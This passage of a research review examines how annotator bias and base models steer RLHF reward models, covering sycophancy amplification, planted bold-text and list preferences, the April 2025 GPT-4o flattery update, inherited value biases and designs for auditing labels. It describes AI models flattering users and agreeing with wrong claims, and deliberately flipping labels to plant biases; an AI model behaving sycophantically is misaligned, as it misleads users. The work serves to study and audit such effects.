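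These figures are closer to a limit than a forecast. The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly and that training continues until it reaches the best solution, but developers usually stop earlier. Many also rescale the rewards, which has the same effect as changing β. The calculation also assumes that, apart from the feature itself, responses with and without it earn the same range of rewards. If flattering responses also contain more errors, and the reward model penalises errors, flattery spreads less or declines.

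The calculation also assumes that the 20% rate holds for each prompt separately. If the starting model always uses a list for a fifth of the prompts and never for the others, the calculation predicts no change, because no prompt gets both kinds of response and so training can't make one more likely than the other.

### When annotators' bias makes a model sycophantic

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this mechanism makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and the response either agrees with the user or corrects them. When optimisation is weak (large β), the model agrees more often if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones.

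An auditor who compares only average rewards can miss a shift towards agreeing responses under strong optimisation. Suppose every correcting response scores 0, while 99% of agreeing responses score −0.1 and the remaining 1% score +0.5. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and with β = 1 their share falls from 20% to about 19%. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.05, their share rises to 98% because training concentrates on the few that score +0.5.

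The reward gap comes from the labels on discordant pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, then average over the pairs that the starting model would produce. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, agreeing responses earn a higher mean reward exactly when the average log-odds are positive. If it fits poorly, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the errors in the fit.

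A sign test, which counts wins, can favour a different kind of response from the average reward. Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the time against 90% of correcting responses, but only 1% of the time against the other 10%, which are unusually convincing. Agreeing responses win 54% of all comparisons, so a sign test would report a lean towards agreement. But their average log-odds of winning is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09, so the average reward favours correction. A win rate is a good guide to the direction of training when preferences are similarly strong across pairs, but not when a few are much stronger.

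To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Increasing N led to a larger number of sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fewer on the other prompts. A model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

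This is good evidence that a reward gap changes behaviour in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence about annotators, because the experiment used finished reward models and did not vary the labels they were trained on. The reward models also scored correction higher on most prompts, so whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the training prompts and the size of the reward gaps.

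Shapira and colleagues conjecture that one cause of the bias may be that people who label answers to their own prompts prefer the response that confirms what they already believe. In HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena, people labeled answers to their own prompts. An auditor could test the conjecture by having other people label a sample of the same comparisons.

They also prove that the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with a user who is wrong. In the example with a 55% lean, the penalty would be 0.2. They have not tested the correction, which would require software that reliably recognises agreement and would leave the model as sycophantic as it was before training.

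### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

The effect of biased labels on a reward model is easier to study when researchers plant the bias themselves. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took comparisons from UltraFeedback and removed every one that contained bold text or lists. They then added a few comparisons between two versions of a response that differed only in format, with the formatted version always labelled as chosen. After training a reward model on each mixture, they measured how often it preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs.

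| Planted comparisons as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The researchers had about 71,600 comparisons before they removed the formatted responses, so 0.7% is at most about 500 comparisons. For lists, around 100 comparisons were enough to create most of the bias. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so most of the changes from one row to the next could be due to chance. The exceptions are the first rise for lists and the last rise for bold text, which are each more than 20 points.

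The percentages make reward models look more fragile than they are. The researchers had removed all other examples of the format, so the only evidence about it came from the planted comparisons, which all favored the same choice. In ordinary data, where annotators sometimes choose the list and sometimes the paragraph, a few hundred one-sided labels would have much less influence. An auditor should look at the share of biased labels among pairs whose responses differ in the feature, because their share of the whole dataset is not very informative. The risk is greatest for features that rarely vary within a pair, and an audit also has the fewest pairs to examine for those features.

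The researchers used the biased reward models to train language models, which then used both bold text and lists more often. Most of these experiments used a reward model trained on data with 0.7% planted comparisons for bold text and 1.4% for lists, so the paper's claim about "less than 1%" of the data applies mainly to the reward models. The increase was larger when the language model kept writing new responses for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. After 20,000 prompts, the model that kept writing new responses was about as biased as one that had learned from a fixed batch of 60,000.

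Even so, fewer than 30% of responses contained bold text by the end of training, although the formula allows for nearly all of them to contain it. The reward model may have scored bold text only slightly higher in most pairs, and training ended after a limited number of prompts.

General test scores don't always show this kind of damage. Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 reward models, three of them trained on deliberately flipped labels. Among the reward models that shared the language model's base and prompts, those trained on unflipped labels scored from 50 to 69 on RewardBench 2, but the resulting language models all averaged about 60 on nine tasks. The language models trained with the three flipped-label reward models averaged 56, 54 and 38, compared with 54 before training. Large differences between reward models may therefore leave average performance almost unchanged,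 so developers have to measure a bias directly to know whether it has carried over.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update, which had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

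OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. According to the company's early assessment, each change looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

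The amplification formula shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off agreeing responses and the thumbs signal adds 0.2, for a total of −0.1. With β = 0.05, training cuts the share of such responses from 20% to about 3%. If developers halve the weight of the main signal, the total becomes +0.05 and the share rises to 40% instead. The bias in the users' ratings is the same in both cases, so auditing the ratings alone could not show which model would result.

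OpenAI's checks missed the problem for several reasons. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones that could block a release measured sycophancy. Small trials with real users also looked good, partly because the company judged them by ratings, preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a trial that measures their approval has the same bias as the training signal. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

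The case is plausible evidence that biased feedback reached a widely used product. It does not show how much the feedback contributed, because OpenAI reports no otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it has biases before it is trained on any labels. Malik and colleagues had reward models built on three families of language models (Tulu, Llama and Qwen) rank responses from eight models to 977 prompts. Each group ranked its own family's responses slightly higher than the other groups did. The difference was statistically significant and persisted among reward models trained on the same preference data. The preference data also had an effect, since reward models trained on Tulu's data ranked Tulu's responses higher.

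*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar differences in values between reward models built on different language models. The researchers had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For models built on Google's Gemma, an average of five of the ten best-scoring words concerned relationships, such as "love", and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For models built on Meta's Llama, an average of 2.3 of the ten concerned achievement or freedom. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before preference training.

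The researchers then trained reward models from both families on the same data with the same settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to counteract the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even that did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. Many feedback datasets, including PRISM, are much smaller.

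One-word answers are a narrow test, and the models in the training experiment had only two or three billion parameters. The result still makes sense if few comparisons in the data pitted love against freedom. When a dataset has too few relevant comparisons to measure a preference, training on its labels doesn't push the reward model away from the preference it started with. An auditor who finds a value in a reward model that the dataset couldn't have measured should therefore first suspect that it came from the base model.

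The baseline in the format experiment may be another example. That reward model preferred bold text in 57.5% of pairs, although its training data contained none. The preference could have come from the underlying language model, which already used a lot of bold text. But with only 200 pairs, 57.5% is also close to what chance would produce.

### Do annotators' traits pass through neutral answers?

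Annotators' traits might also reach a model through comparisons unrelated to those traits. Language models can pass traits to each other through unrelated data. In a 2025 experiment, a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a copy of the same model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. If preference labels worked similarly, a model trained on Americans' choices between recipes might pick up American political opinions, and auditors checking the recipes would find nothing wrong.

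A small test with PRISM found no reliable sign that bias in the labels carries into the trained model. Researchers took about 600 comparisons each from participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial topics. They trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each set and gave all four copies international survey questions. No copy matched its own country's answers reliably better than it matched the other countries'. The American and British copies differed slightly in style, such as in how many colons they used, but a classifier could tell their texts apart only 53% of the time.

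This is weak evidence that such transfer never happens, because 600 comparisons may be too few to change opinions that a model learned from its original training text. Transfer may also be weaker here than in the owl experiment, where the model with the trait wrote the training data itself, because PRISM's participants only chose between responses that other models had written.

### Designs that can identify the cause

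The most direct way to test whether labels caused a model's behaviour is to change them and train again. The auditor corrects the suspicious labels, keeps the prompts, responses, base model and settings the same, and compares how often models trained on the original and corrected labels show the behaviour. Movva and colleagues did this for a reward model by flipping LMArena votes. Because training varies by chance, each set of labels needs several runs with different random seeds.

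The comparison also needs a control in which the auditor changes the same number of labels at random. This control is especially important when the auditor deletes comparisons. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed 57% of a larger training set by deleting every comparison that contained bold text or lists. The format preferences nearly disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 98.3% to 92.2%. Deleting a random 57% would have shown how much of that drop came from having less data.

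To measure the base model's influence, the auditor keeps the data fixed and changes the base model. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from Tulu on the same preferences with the same settings, and the language models trained with them averaged 59.5 and 60.3 on the nine tasks. Replacing the reward model's base with Llama lowered the average to 56.4, although that reward model did better on RewardBench 2. The two Tulu runs differed by only 0.8 points, which suggests that chance accounts for only a small part of the drop.

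Varying both the base model and the fine-tuning data is better still. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two language models that had responded differently to their original fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each on its own dataset and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds for every combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The datasets contained instructions with example answers, so the result may not apply to preference labels, which mark some answers as better than others.

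Dividing the blame into percentages can be misleading, as the amplification formula shows. Suppose a feature appears in 20% of one base model's responses and 2% of another's, and developers train both models with β = 0.05.

| Base model | Annotators have no preference | Annotators choose the feature 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the feature in 20% of responses | 20% | 93% |
| Writes the feature in 2% of responses | 2% | 53% |

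The biased labels add 73 points in the first row and 51 in the second. Switching base models changes the result by 18 points with neutral labels and by 40 with biased ones. Because the effect of each factor depends on the other, it is clearer to report all four results.

### Planted biases as a check on the audit

An auditor can also plant a bias to find out whether the audit would detect it.

1. Make several copies of the dataset. In some of them, flip enough labels to shift a feature's win rate by a known amount. If the feature wins half of 4,000 discordant pairs, flipping 200 of the 2,000 that it lost raises its win rate to 55%.
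2. Give all the copies to auditors who don't know which ones have changed or which feature to look for.
3. Count how often they find the planted bias and how accurately they estimate its size. Their reports on the unchanged copies show how often they would have named the same feature anyway.
4. Repeat this with smaller and larger biases, and train a model on each copy to see how much of the bias carries over.

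The last step uses a measurement of the developer's own training process instead of the amplification formula, which shows how small a bias the audit must be able to detect. The third step needs many altered copies to estimate the auditors' detection rate precisely. If they find the bias in nine of ten copies, the 95% confidence interval for that rate still runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The same approach can test a single measurement method. Christian and colleagues trained a Gemma model to favour ten words connected with authority. They then tested several methods of scoring the differences between two models to see which best recovered those words, and used that method in the rest of their analysis.

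Planted biases are usually easier to find than natural ones, as in the length test for influence functions. The planted comparisons for bold text and lists differed only in format. Auditors can make the test more realistic by flipping labels only for some annotators or topics, and mostly in close comparisons. An audit that finds an easy planted bias may still miss subtler ones, but an audit that misses the planted bias would probably also miss a natural bias of the same size.
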